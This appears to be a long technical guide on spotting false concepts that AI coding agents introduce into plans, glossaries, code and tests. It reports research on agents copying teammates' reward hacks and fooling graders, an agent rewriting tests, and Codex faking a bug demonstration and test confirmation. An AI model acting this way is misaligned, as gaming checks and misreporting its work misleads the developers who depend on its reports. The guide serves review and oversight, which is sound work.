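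The researchers had refined these messages over many generations to make them spread, but no one has refined a claim about queue ordering that way. Such a claim also contains nothing odd that a warning could describe, so the near-immunity probably wouldn't extend to it.

### Following one claim along a chain

Agents also correct some of the errors they receive. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. The first agent answered a prompt, and each later agent wrote a new answer after receiving the prompt and all earlier answers.

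To follow individual errors, the researchers split each answer into single factual claims. They scored each claim from 0 (supported) to 1 (unsupported) by comparing it with reference facts and having another model judge it. They then matched each claim with the claim closest in meaning in the next answer. The table shows what happened to the claims at each step.

| Outcome | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
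|---|---|---|
| False claim corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| False claim weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| False claim preserved | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| False claim amplified | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Claim deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| True claim distorted or needlessly removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Claim changed into a different one | 2.1% | 1.3% |

In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.42 for the first answer to 0.27 for the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%, partly because later agents removed or damaged true claims along with false ones.

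An agent's position in the chain may explain less of this improvement than it seems to. In the main runs, GPT-5.3 apparently always came first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. Llama's average over all its answers matches the average for third agents to six decimal places. The fall in scores could therefore partly reflect differences between the models. In a separate test of all six orders, chains that ended with Llama scored 0.26 to 0.27, and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.33 to 0.34. GPT-5.3 still did better at the end of a chain than at the start, where it averaged 0.42, so reading other models' answers seems to have helped it.

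Errors were more common in answers that strayed further from the prompt. They also varied by topic, with average scores of 0.27 for photosynthesis and 0.49 for black holes. But the models' training data covered every topic, so a later agent could use what it already knew to correct an earlier one. An agent that receives a claim about the shop's private design can't do this because it has no prior knowledge of the design, just as the models that Chen and colleagues tested had none of the invented companies they were asked about.

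### Copying what others do

Later agents can also learn by example from finished work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on whether agents copy a teammate's cheat. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could fail the test or stop and report it. In most of the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected.

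Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Among agents in teams that had seen nobody cheat, 33% cheated in the first round. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence telling agents that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents can still copy a rejected cheat if it stays visible. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

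Most of these results come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and other models behaved differently. After seeing one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time, up from 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra cheated 58% of the time, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

*Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Daine Mawer, December 2026) looked for the same effect in an ordinary code repository. Mawer wrote a small checkout library with a function that adds sales tax. Two of its tests implied a rate of 15%, but a third expected 100 to become 116. The only way to pass all three without editing the tests was to write a special case for 100. Some copies of the library already contained a similar special case for another number, with a comment saying that it had been approved in a pull request.

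In 200 runs of Claude Code with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, no agent wrote the special case. But in the 80 runs where the code already contained the old special case, no agent removed it either. Leaving it alone was defensible, because Mawer had asked the agents to fix a failing test, not to tidy the library. Still, an agent that doesn't copy nearby bad code may leave it for the next agent to find.

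The two studies conflict less than they appear to from their headline figures. Mawer used only Claude models, and the one Claude model in Vaid's experiments did not copy the cheat either. Mawer concludes that cheating spreads through a team's rules for accepting work and not through its code. Vaid's results support the claim about rules but not the claim about code. Removing the sentence about acceptance from a record that contained a cheat reduced copying only from 81 to 68 of 84 agents, so the example had a strong effect of its own. Mawer's 80 runs are also too few to rule out a copying rate of up to about 4%.

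Claude models are not always more resistant. Vaid reports that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did in the experiments in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026). Hu and colleagues also found that agents running on small open models could lead stronger commercial models to cheat. Behaviour was mixed within the group of 100 Google Gemini agents that Constantin (2026) describes in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*. While the agents worked on mathematical conjectures, a way of fooling the grader spread among them in 27 minutes. About 14% used it despite instructions not to cheat, and a quarter reported it.

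Vaid and Mawer both measured how agents behaved, not whether they believed a false concept. An agent can copy a cheat while knowing that the test is wrong. When Vaid added a note to the record admitting that the test was faulty, 81% of the gpt-5.6-luna agents still cheated. An agent that omits a check because of the account-order guarantee presumably believes the guarantee, and it has no instruction against relying on documented behaviour. Claude's good record in these experiments is therefore only mildly reassuring. The agents could see from the problem itself that the test was wrong, but an agent reading the shop's code has no way to tell that the guarantee is false.

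Cheating also carried over only weakly through written notes, which are the main way a false concept spreads. Within one conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Notes can still carry a false claim about queue ordering word for word, even though the next agent may not pick up the first agent's habits.

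The timing of an objection made a large difference in Vaid's experiments. An honest agent posted a message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule against cheating. After this warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not yet marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it had. If false concepts behave similarly, an objection to the account-order guarantee would do the most good before anyone merges the first handler that relies on it.

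## Checking a new concept before code is built on it

While an agent's plan is still only text, removing a false concept from it means deleting a sentence. Early corrections also did more good than late ones in Chen and colleagues' experiments, which is another reason to check at this stage. The procedure below draws on practitioners' accounts and findings about related errors. Nobody has tested it as a whole, so nobody knows how many false concepts it would catch or how many sound plans it would delay.

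A plan's polish is a poor guide to its accuracy. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, most of them at one large technology company. The developers wrote plans with their agents to reduce later review and repair, but several also treated a good-looking plan as a sign that the finished code was good.

### The questions, in order

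1. List every term, guarantee and rule that the plan introduces.
2. For each one, ask what it means in ordinary words.
3. Ask what outside evidence supports it.
4. Ask what someone would observe if it were false.
5. Ask what the design would lose without it.
6. Accept it, test it or strike it.

Listing the guarantees a plan relies on takes some care because they often appear only in passing. Words such as "always", "guarantees" and "cannot happen" are worth checking, as is any sentence explaining why the code doesn't need to do something. Some guarantees may not be written down at all, so the reviewer should also ask which failures the plan leaves unhandled and why. An agent can draft the list, but a person should compare it with the full plan.

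Asking what a new term means exposes terms that have no meaning. A usable answer describes the inputs, the outputs and what happens in between, without reusing the plan's own vocabulary. "The settlement coherence layer keeps settlements coherent" fails this test because it only restates the name.

If nobody can describe an observation that would show a claim to be false, the claim may be a decision, which needs an owner's approval, or just a name, which needs a definition.

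If the design would lose nothing without the new concept, the concept can be dropped, as the tombstones in the Greenhouse ticket could have been. If the design would need an added check without it, the concept is replacing a safeguard and needs strong evidence.

A reviewer should accept a claim only if the evidence supports it as the plan uses it, and should write the source beside it. If a short experiment could settle the matter, SSW, an Australian software consultancy, suggests running one with a fixed time limit. Otherwise the reviewer should delete the claim from the plan file, where a later session could read it, even if nobody has shown that it is false. The online shop doesn't have to disprove the account-order guarantee, because a refund handler that checks for the charge works whether or not events arrive in order.

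*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) describes a workflow with a similar evidence step. Before planning, Claude Code writes a specification with a table of technical claims and must confirm each claim in a source it has opened. A separate reviewer agent checks each document against a fixed list of defects, and a person approves it before the next stage. In four projects, the first review found a blocking defect in 15 of 20 documents. Six later reviews found blocking defects in revised documents even though the previous review had found none, so a revised plan also needs a fresh list of concepts. Abdo and Brom ran the workflow on their own projects without a comparison group, and their counts don't separate false concepts from other defects.

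### What counts as outside evidence

A citation to `docs/architecture.md` is not outside evidence if an agent wrote that file. By default, agents mostly consult this kind of source. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) examined 557 real sessions. Instruction files and agents' working notes made up 60.5% of the agents' interactions with documentation, and API reference manuals made up 1.3%. Gao and Chen saw no case of an agent explicitly checking code against documentation. Their data covered only files in the repository, so agents may have read more manuals on the web. Still, a reviewer who wants an agent to consult a vendor's manual should ask for it by name.

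Automated plan review can also miss a false concept. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a process in which a reviewer agent, a critic agent and the main agent must all agree on a plan before anyone writes code. The reviewer and critic receive the plan, the instruction file, the architecture documents and related code. The reviewer assesses eight qualities, including clarity, consistency and correctness, but doesn't assess whether the plan has support from outside the project.

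An agent's own confirmation that a new concept is correct adds little evidence. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, some agents were right only 53% of the time when judging whether code was correct.

Agents can answer some questions by checking the repository. Pandey's *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard* describes a workflow at Salesforce in which every plan must cite evidence from the repository. Before coding starts, a "Skeptic Agent" looks for imagined dependencies and unnecessary abstractions. Agents look up facts, such as whether a utility exists, and leave judgements, such as how a product should behave, to people. On one feature, the only question left for a person was how much of a setting to clear when a user disconnected it from its data.

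Existing code is good evidence that a component exists. But Pandey also lets agents answer lookups from documentation and architecture rules, so an agent could find the account-order guarantee there and treat it as confirmed. When no search finds a component, SSW advises treating it as "unverified, not absent", because it may have another name or belong to another service.

Someone also has to open the cited source and check that it supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses models cited were fabricated. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked the citations in research reports by 14 models. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77%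 of the claims. More searching made this worse, with GPT-5.4's score falling from 79% with two tool calls to 17% with 150. The scoring may be somewhat harsh, because it applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage. The reports were also not about code. Even so, a relevant link is clearly not enough to accept a guarantee.

The same care applies to a named standard. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes an agent that wrote software for SSH, a protocol for secure remote connections. RFC 4253, the SSH standard, derives encryption keys by combining four values in this order:

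K, H, X, session identifier

The agent's code swapped H and X. A proof checker accepted every proof about the code because nobody had required a proof that the order was correct. The opening exchange with another SSH program succeeded, but the first encrypted packet failed. A plan containing the phrase "keys as in RFC 4253" would have cited a real and relevant document. To catch the error, a reviewer had to find the line in the standard and compare it with the design.

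When a new concept relies on a measurement, the reviewer should check what was actually measured. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) examines a healthcare platform whose operator had no formal software training and approved each proposed approach before agents built it. Several of the platform's backup monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had occurred, but not that a usable backup existed. If a plan relies on "verified backups", the reviewer should ask whether anyone has restored one.

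### The account-order guarantee under the four questions

Suppose the shop uses Amazon SQS, a queue service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and receives payment events from the payment company Stripe. SQS offers standard queues and FIFO ("first in, first out") queues.

| Question | Answer that sounds sufficient | Answer that is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| What does it mean? | "The queue preserves account-level ordering." | "No worker starts a refund before the shop has recorded its charge." |
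| What supports it? | "It is a FIFO queue, and AWS promises strict order." | The conditions in AWS's manual, compared with the shop's settings, and Stripe's rules on delivery |
| What would we observe if it were false? | "The tests would fail." | "A refund handler would start and find no charge in the database." |
| What would we lose without it? | "The design depends on it." | "We would add a check for the charge and a way to fetch a missing one." |

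The evidence question takes the most work to answer because the answer in the middle column is partly true. AWS's *Using the message group ID with Amazon SQS FIFO Queues* describes messages in one group as "always processed one at a time, in strict order", and an agent could quote those words accurately but still be wrong about the shop.

The reviewer first has to confirm that the queue is a FIFO queue. A message group ID in the code doesn't prove it, because standard queues accept the same attribute and use it for a different purpose.

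Each account also needs its own message group. According to AWS's *FIFO queue delivery logic in Amazon SQS*, SQS guarantees order only within a group, and messages from different groups may overtake one another. The same page recommends giving each sending program its own group when several write to one queue. If one program sends charges and another sends refunds, following that advice would put a customer's charge and refund in different groups.

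Failed messages create another exception. Many teams set up a dead-letter queue, where SQS moves a message after workers have failed to process it a set number of times. If SQS moves a charge there, workers can process the refund behind it without having processed the charge. AWS's *Using dead-letter queues in Amazon SQS* advises against using a dead-letter queue with a FIFO queue where exact order matters.

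Even with all these settings right, SQS preserves only the order in which messages reach the queue. Stripe doesn't guarantee that it delivers events in the order they occurred, and it retries failed deliveries for up to three days. If the shop's server is down when Stripe first reports a charge, the refund may enter the queue before the charge, and SQS would preserve that wrong order. Sorting by creation time wouldn't fix this, because Stripe records the time only to the second for one common event format and advises developers not to use it for ordering.

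So the reviewer removes the guarantee. The refund handler should check for the charge and, if it is missing, retrieve it from Stripe, which is the kind of recovery Stripe recommends. A narrower guarantee can replace the original if the settings support it: "Workers process each account's messages one at a time, in the order the queue received them."

With another queue, the reviewer would ask the same questions but check different conditions. Apache Kafka, for instance, splits a stream into smaller logs called partitions and keeps messages in order only within each partition. Confluent's *Kafka Partitioning Introduction* explains that messages with the same key go to the same partition, so the reviewer would check whether the shop uses the account as the key.

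### The formula that everyone approved

No vendor publishes a manual for a project's own formulas, but a reviewer can try them with numbers. Zhu, in *The Design Doc Was Wrong. AI Trusted It Anyway*, describes a side project in which Claude wrote a design document containing this formula:

Result = fieldA × 100 × fieldB × 100 / 10000

The project stored both fields multiplied by 100 to keep two decimal places. Zhu reviewed the document, and another model, DeepSeek, implemented the formula. A review agent confirmed that the code matched the design, and Zhu approved the change. Then Zhu opened the simulator and saw 120,000 where the value should have been 1,200.

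Zhu concludes that the divisor should have been 1,000,000, but the explanation in the post doesn't quite work. If the true values are *A* and *B*, the stored numbers are 100*A* and 100*B*, and their product is

100*A* × 100*B* = 10,000 × *A* × *B*

Dividing by 10,000 gives *A* × *B*, so the design's divisor is right for an ordinary product. If one field is a percentage, the divisor is too small by a factor of 100, because 15% means 0.15, not 15. Zhu doesn't say what the fields held, but a percentage would explain an error of exactly that size.

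Zhu recommends substituting concrete numbers. Zhu's example uses stored values of 10,000 and 1,200, with an expected result of 12. The table adds possible meanings for those numbers and a less convenient example. The stored numbers multiply to 12,000,000 in every row.

| What the fields hold | Stored numbers | Right answer | Product ÷ 10,000 | Product ÷ 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rate of 100.00 for 12.00 hours | 10,000 and 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 12 |
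| 100% of 12.00 | 10,000 and 1,200 | 12 | 1,200 | 12 |
| 15% of 80.00 | 1,500 and 8,000 | 12 | 1,200 | 12 |

A reviewer can't tell which divisor is correct from the stored numbers alone. One who substituted 100 and 12 and multiplied them would have expected 1,200 and approved the faulty design. The reviewer has to work out the expected answer from what the quantities mean. Anyone who knows that the formula should calculate a 15% fee on an order of 80.00 can see that 1,200 is far too high.

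Asking what "fieldA" means would have raised a further problem. If it means the stored number, the formula multiplies by 100 a second time.

Checking a formula against one example may not be enough. Philipp's agent also wrote an encoder for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme with several size settings. The encoder always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest setting. It passed the official test values for that setting and failed those for the larger ones. A reviewer should try a formula on at least two cases whose differences could expose an error, such as a small order and a large one, or a fee of 15% and a fee of zero.

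### What a glossary can and cannot do

A glossary, a short file that defines the project's terms, lets a team settle what each term means once instead of in every review. *The Curse of Six Logins* (Pike, 2026) describes a large web application in which "login" could mean a username, an active session, a form or a data model, among other things. The application also had a half-finished `login-service` and a separate `LoginService`. Agents assigned to replace the sign-in system kept confusing these meanings and making false assumptions. All of these things existed, but an agent that reads a true statement about sessions as one about usernames ends up with a false concept.

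Pike also complains that Fable 5, an Anthropic model, makes up metaphors and uses them throughout a codebase. Trying to define a metaphor for the glossary can help the team find a plainer name. If the "refund spine" turns out to be a list of steps for issuing a refund, the team can call it `refund_steps` and doesn't need a glossary entry.

Clear definitions can also simplify the code. Pike's team was building Powerplant, a product that tracked the cost of work with coding agents. The team had built parallel implementations because Anthropic and OpenAI disagree on whether `input_tokens`, a count of the text sent to a model, includes text that the provider has cached. Working through a file called `cost-terms.md` let them remove the unnecessary complexity. Pike argues that unclear terms multiply because agents that are unsure how something works tend to leave it alone and add a nearly identical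 concept beside it.

To write a glossary, Pike suggests having Claude review the code and ask questions until it can define a minimal set of terms in simple English. The developer and the agent agree on the wording, and the developer then goes through it with a colleague. None of these steps asks for evidence that an entry is true. The following entry could pass all of them:

> **Account-order guarantee:** each customer's payment events arrive in the order in which they happened.

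The definition is false, but it is clear and matches the comments in the shop's code, and the glossary now makes it look like agreed vocabulary. Agents that would have hesitated over an unfamiliar phrase in a comment can look it up and find an official-looking definition.

Entries that state an intention or contract the code doesn't show are hard to do without, because they are the most likely to help. In small experiments, *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) found that a description improved a model's work only when it supplied this kind of information. Descriptions that restated readable code added nothing. But when the code doesn't show a contract, a reader can't tell from the code whether the contract described in the entry is false.

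A team can treat definitions and claims differently. An entry for a name should point to the thing it names, such as the file that defines a session. An entry that promises some behaviour should include its source, its conditions and the person who checked it:

> **Account order** means that workers process each account's messages in the order the queue received them. It requires a FIFO queue, the account as message group and no dead-letter queue. It does not cover events that Stripe delivers late. The source is the AWS manual, which [name] checked on [date].

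### Which concepts deserve the full check

Checking every noun in every plan would use up much of the time that agents save. Abdo and Brom cite earlier research in which practitioners found that written specifications made agents more reliable but that planning and review took more effort.

A rough calculation shows where the effort pays. Let *p* be the chance that a concept is false, *d* the chance that the check would reveal this, *L* the cost of discovering it later and *c* the cost of the check. The check is worth doing if

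*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a check takes half an hour and reveals 80% of false concepts. If a later repair would take 20 hours, the check saves time on average whenever the concept has more than about a 3% chance of being false. If the repair would take one hour, the chance must exceed about 63%. Nobody has reliable figures for how likely a concept is to be false or what share of false concepts a check reveals, but repair time varies so much between concepts that a reviewer can often decide from repair time alone.

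*L* is large when many files will depend on the concept, or when the concept is the reason for leaving out a safeguard, such as a check for a charge, a backup, a permission test or a limit on retries. Code without the safeguard may appear to work for months, and the eventual loss can include customers' money as well as repair time. All the questions are worth asking about these concepts, even if the plan states them in one short sentence.

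SSW proposes checking any assumption that would materially change the work if it were wrong. In its example, an AI plans to add a freight surcharge to a shop by inserting one row into a database. But the database has nowhere to store surcharges, and the existing calculation doesn't look them up, so the job also needs new storage and new code. Checking the database's structure takes a few minutes and changes the estimate before anyone approves it.

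A quick look is enough for other concepts, such as the name of a helper function used in one file, a library method that the first run will call, or a layout choice that someone can reverse in minutes. *Reviewing Claude Code's work* applies a similar rule, which is to review the plan when redoing the work would take a lot of time or effort, and the result when it would take little. Reviewing the result works if it reveals the mistake. A missing check for a charge takes minutes to add, but an ordinary run won't show the need for it.

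A concept may need more checking after the plan is approved. A name that one file uses may later appear in a glossary, an instruction file or the design of another component. Whoever moves it there should ask the full set of questions about it, because it got only a quick check when people expected little to depend on it.

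## Reviewing code and tests that rest on a concept

A false concept that gets past plan review, or that an agent adds while coding, reaches the reviewer in a pull request. By then the agent has written code based on it, and usually tests that pass. The code and tests make the concept look better supported, but they also give the reviewer something to run.

The table compares the available checks based on how each one works, because no study appears to have tested all of them on the four kinds of false concept.

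| Check | Component that does not exist | Real idea applied where it does not hold | Invented rule or guarantee | Name with no definite meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler or package lookup | Yes, if the code uses the name | No | No | No |
| Existing tests | Yes, if they run that code | Only if they reproduce the real conditions | Only if it breaks an older requirement | No |
| Tests by the same agent | Yes, if they run that code | Rarely | Rarely | No |
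| Tests written from an outside requirement | Yes, if they run that code | If the requirement covers the conditions | If the requirement contradicts it | No |
| Randomised and fault-injecting tests | Yes, if they run that code | Often | Guarantees often, rules rarely | No |
| Second model | Usually | Sometimes | If it consults outside evidence | Unreliably, since it may make up a definition |
| Human expert | Usually, but slowly | If the expert knows the conditions | If the expert knows the product or owns the rule | Yes, by asking what it does |

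### Compilers, lookups and existing tests

A compiler checks only the names that the code uses, and a package lookup stops helping once somebody registers the invented name, as Eriksen did with `react-codeshift`. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) replaced programmers' commits in open-source projects with model-written ones. Code with undeclared identifiers didn't compile, but other changes passed the project's test suite even though they were wrong.

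Tests written before a concept was introduced can't be based on its assumption, but they seldom check it either. The online shop's older tests may check that a refund reduces a customer's balance, but not what happens when the refund arrives before its charge. A reviewer should also run the tests from before the pull request, because agents sometimes rewrite tests, as Codex CLI did in Xu and Wu's experiment.

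### Circular testing

In circular testing, the code and its test rest on the same false assumption, so the test passes. The shop's single-worker test, for example, would fail if the handler got the refund amount wrong, but it can't expose the false account-order guarantee, because the charge always arrives first.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examines 249 completed runs in which agents submitted wrong code for finite element programs, which calculate how structures bend and vibrate. In 71 of these runs (28.5%), the agent's tests shared an error with its code. Inadequate test coverage was more common, at 73.1%, and many runs had both problems. These percentages are approximate because AI judges classified the runs, and the first three judges agreed on every label in only 104 cases.

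Seeing faulty code makes a model worse at testing it. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write short programs and kept the faulty ones, except those whose faults were easy to expose. They counted a fault as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests detected 14% of the faults when a model wrote them after the faulty code in the same conversation, and 25% when it wrote them in a new conversation from the task description alone.

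Giving a model both the description and the code barely helped. Its tests detected only about two percentage points more of the faults than tests written from the code alone. Asking it to reason step by step or to check its own tests did not close the gap. With the self-checking prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 but detected fewer faults.

Tests based on the description often triggered faulty behaviour less than the other tests did, but they detected more faults. This suggests that the other tests triggered the faulty behaviour but treated it as the expected result.

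Coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, doesn't reveal the problem. In that study it was above 95% for every model, whether the tests came before or after the code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) notes that a test with a wrong expected result passes on the faulty code and covers it, so a team that judges tests by pass rate and coverage will rate that test as good. According to *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), coverage is a moderately good guide to bug detection when models write tests from bug-free code, but not when they write them from buggy code. A reviewer usually doesn't know whether the code had bugs when the model wrote the tests.

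### Where the expected result comes from

A test compares what a program does with what it should do. An agent can find out what the program does by running it, but it needs another source for what the program should do.

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) uses a method that a reviewer can copy. It keeps the inputs from existing tests, removes the expected results, and has a model fill them in from the written description without access to the code.

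Hamdi and colleagues went further and gave coding and testing to separate agents. The tester received the task description and a compiled program that it could run but not read. It wrote tests, told the coder which ones failed, and alone decided when to submit. The pair had an 88.8% chance of succeeding three times in a row on a task, compared with at most 78.8% for agents that tested their own work. But the pair ran on Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and none of the solo agents used either model, so the improvement may come partly from stronger models.

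The choice of model to write the tests also matters. Fable 5.1 was the best of 15 models at writing the programs without running them, with 87.1% correct. But only 49.9% of its tests both accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones, compared with 82.6% of GPT-6 Astra's.

Hiding the code from a tester does little good if the tester works from a description based on that code. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) notes that a description a model generates from a program "remains code-derived". When Konstantinou and colleagues had models summarise faulty code before testing it, the fault detection rate was 15.5 percentage points lower than with tests written from the original description. In the shop, a tester that gets the agent's design note will read about the account-order guarantee in it and may write the same single-worker test.

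When code rests on a false premise, more tests from the same source don't fix it. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied programs that models generated from false premises, where a verifier used model-written tests to pick the best candidate. Extra tests from the same verifier raised the pass rate by only 0.97 percentage points. Generating new candidates produced some correct programs, but the verifier rarely selected them.

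The specification has to come from outside the model that wrote the code, and for a business rule this usually means from a person. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma (2026) asked five models to work out expected results from business requirements, without seeing the code. The results varied widely between models and between the ten real bugs in the study. Ma wrote each requirement by hand after comparing the faulty program with its repair, so the knowledge of the correct behavior came from the programmers who fixed the bug.

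The outside specification can be short. When Konstantinou and colleagues made the task descriptions deliberately vague, tests written from the descriptions alone still detected 10.6 to 14.0 percentage points more faults than tests written from the description and code together. The shop's owner could write one sentence: "No refund goes out unless we have recorded the charge, whatever order the messages arrive in." A tester who reads it has an obvious reason to try sending the refund message before the charge message.

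A test can also contain an invented rule. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes two agents that each wrote a program to check repairs to Django, a web framework. Both programs rejected all ten faulty repairs, but one also rejected all four correct repairs because it wrongly disallowed changes to the part of the code they edited. That program had passed all its self-tests, which placed the repair where the program allowed it. When an agent's test fails, a reviewer should therefore find out who set the requirement before asking anyone to change the code.

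### Testing the account-order guarantee

The easiest useful test takes one run and doesn't involve the queue. The reviewer gives the refund handler a refund whose charge isn't in the database. The shop depends on the guarantee there if the handler pays the refund anyway, but not if it waits for the charge or fetches it.

Testing the guarantee itself takes more work. The shop could send a charge and then a refund for each of many test accounts, run ten workers, and count the refunds that start before their charges are in the database. Suppose order fails with probability *p* for each pair, independently of the other pairs. The chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* pairs is

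1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If order fails once in 2,000 pairs, *p* is 0.0005.

| Pairs tested | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 39.4% |
| 10,000 | 99.3% |

A test with 100 pairs would miss the fault 95% of the time. The shop would need about 6,000 pairs to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

A test that finds no failures only limits how common they can be. After *n* pairs without a failure, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, or about one in 3,300 for 10,000 pairs. A shop that handles 1,000 pairs a day could still have a failure every three or four days.

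The calculation also assumes that the test reproduces the conditions in which order fails. Suppose the shop's programmers send all of an account's events to the same worker, which finishes each event before starting the next. While that worker keeps running, *p* is zero, and a million pairs would pass. Then an update restarts the worker after it has taken a charge from the queue but before it has recorded it. Many queues wait before they hand out an unfinished message again, so the restarted worker may process the refund before the charge.

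The test should stop a worker several times while it holds a charge. If each restart has an even chance of reversing the pair, five restarts reveal the fault with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Causing failures on purpose to see how a system responds is called fault injection. The same test can also deliver a message twice or delay responses from a stand-in for the card company.

Randomised testing, or fuzzing, lets a program choose the inputs, their order and the timing of each fault. This can expose harmful combinations that nobody thought of in advance, provided someone has stated what must never happen, such as a refund without a charge. A reviewer should investigate each failure before blaming the product, because *LLM-Based Test Generation* warns that a crash may come from a generated test that misuses an interface.

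### How well programmers judge a model's assertions

Some researchers have suggested that people review short statements of what code should do, such as assertions, instead of the code itself. An assertion is a line that raises an error if a given condition is false. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, July 2026) reports an experiment that casts doubt on this idea.

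The study included 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals. Each participant received ten short functions, each with a model-written assertion about its result, and judged whether the assertion was correct. The functions came from a set of 26, and each had one correct and one incorrect assertion available. Some assertions came with an explanatory comment, which was not always accurate.

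Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Neither programming experience nor experience with assertions predicted who did better.

The gap was widest for a function that returns the distinct elements two lists have in common. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1], but the incorrect assertion requires [1, 1]. About 92% of participants recognised the correct assertion for this function, and 10% saw that the incorrect one was wrong.

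These rates make approval a weak filter. Suppose 10 of 100 assertions are wrong. Readers like these would accept about 5 of the wrong assertions and 67 of the correct ones, so about 7% of the accepted assertions would be wrong, down from 10%. They would also reject about 23 correct assertions.

Comments didn't improve accuracy overall. Participants did worse when a comment left out part of the assertion's condition than when it was exact. Yet the incomplete comments raised their confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment.

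Older models wrote the assertions, and the functions were short exercises. But participants had the function and its description in front of them. A reviewer of the account-order guarantee lacks that advantage, because nothing in the refund handler shows whether the queue keeps events in order.

In a follow-up study, ten programmers thought aloud while judging assertions. When they decided that an assertion was wrong, they had usually worked through a counterexample, most often to confirm an existing suspicion. In the main experiment, participants who correctly rejected an assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who wrongly accepted one took 97. A reviewer could look for a counterexample before forming an opinion, though Kaufman and Murali did not test whether this helps.

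### A second model as reviewer

A second model reads faster than a person and can check the queue's manual if instructed to. If it is given only the project's files, it may find the guarantee in the design note and report that the handler complies with it, much as the review agent approved Zhu's faulty formula. Its agreement is even weaker evidence when the two models are similar, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

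No study appears to have measured how often model reviewers catch invented design concepts, but the agents in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* judged even ordinary code poorly.

Model reviewers also report errors that aren't there. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) responds to a project that used Claude Opus 5.5 to look for mistakes in published papers and announced 872 "major errors". Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of them. The first on the list criticised a paper for saying that simulations matched observations. Torrey judged the paper's wording perhaps generous but backed by evidence. The model's correction relied too heavily on one calibration that astronomers generally avoid using alone.

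Torrey checked only a few items in papers he knew, so his verdicts don't give an error rate for the whole list. Reviewing papers also differs from reviewing code. But a false alarm can do more harm in a codebase, because a coding agent may act on it and damage correct work.

A reviewer can reduce false alarms by asking for a demonstration of each reported bug. Luu's *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island* describes having several agents independently check each report and produce something a person can inspect, such as a video of the failure, and both steps helped. On average, though, fuzzing found more bugs, found them faster, and raised fewer false alarms than asking a model to look for them.

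The demonstration needs checking too. In 2025, Luu asked Codex to find the commit that had introduced a bug in a user interface. Codex named one, said a test had confirmed it, and then supplied a convincing video in which the feature worked before the commit and failed after it. Luu tried both versions by hand and didn't get the same result. Codex had built an artificial browser environment that made the bug seem to appear. A demonstration counts as outside evidence only if it runs in the real system, and the simplest way to be sure is to run it yourself.

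### Two problems that came to light late

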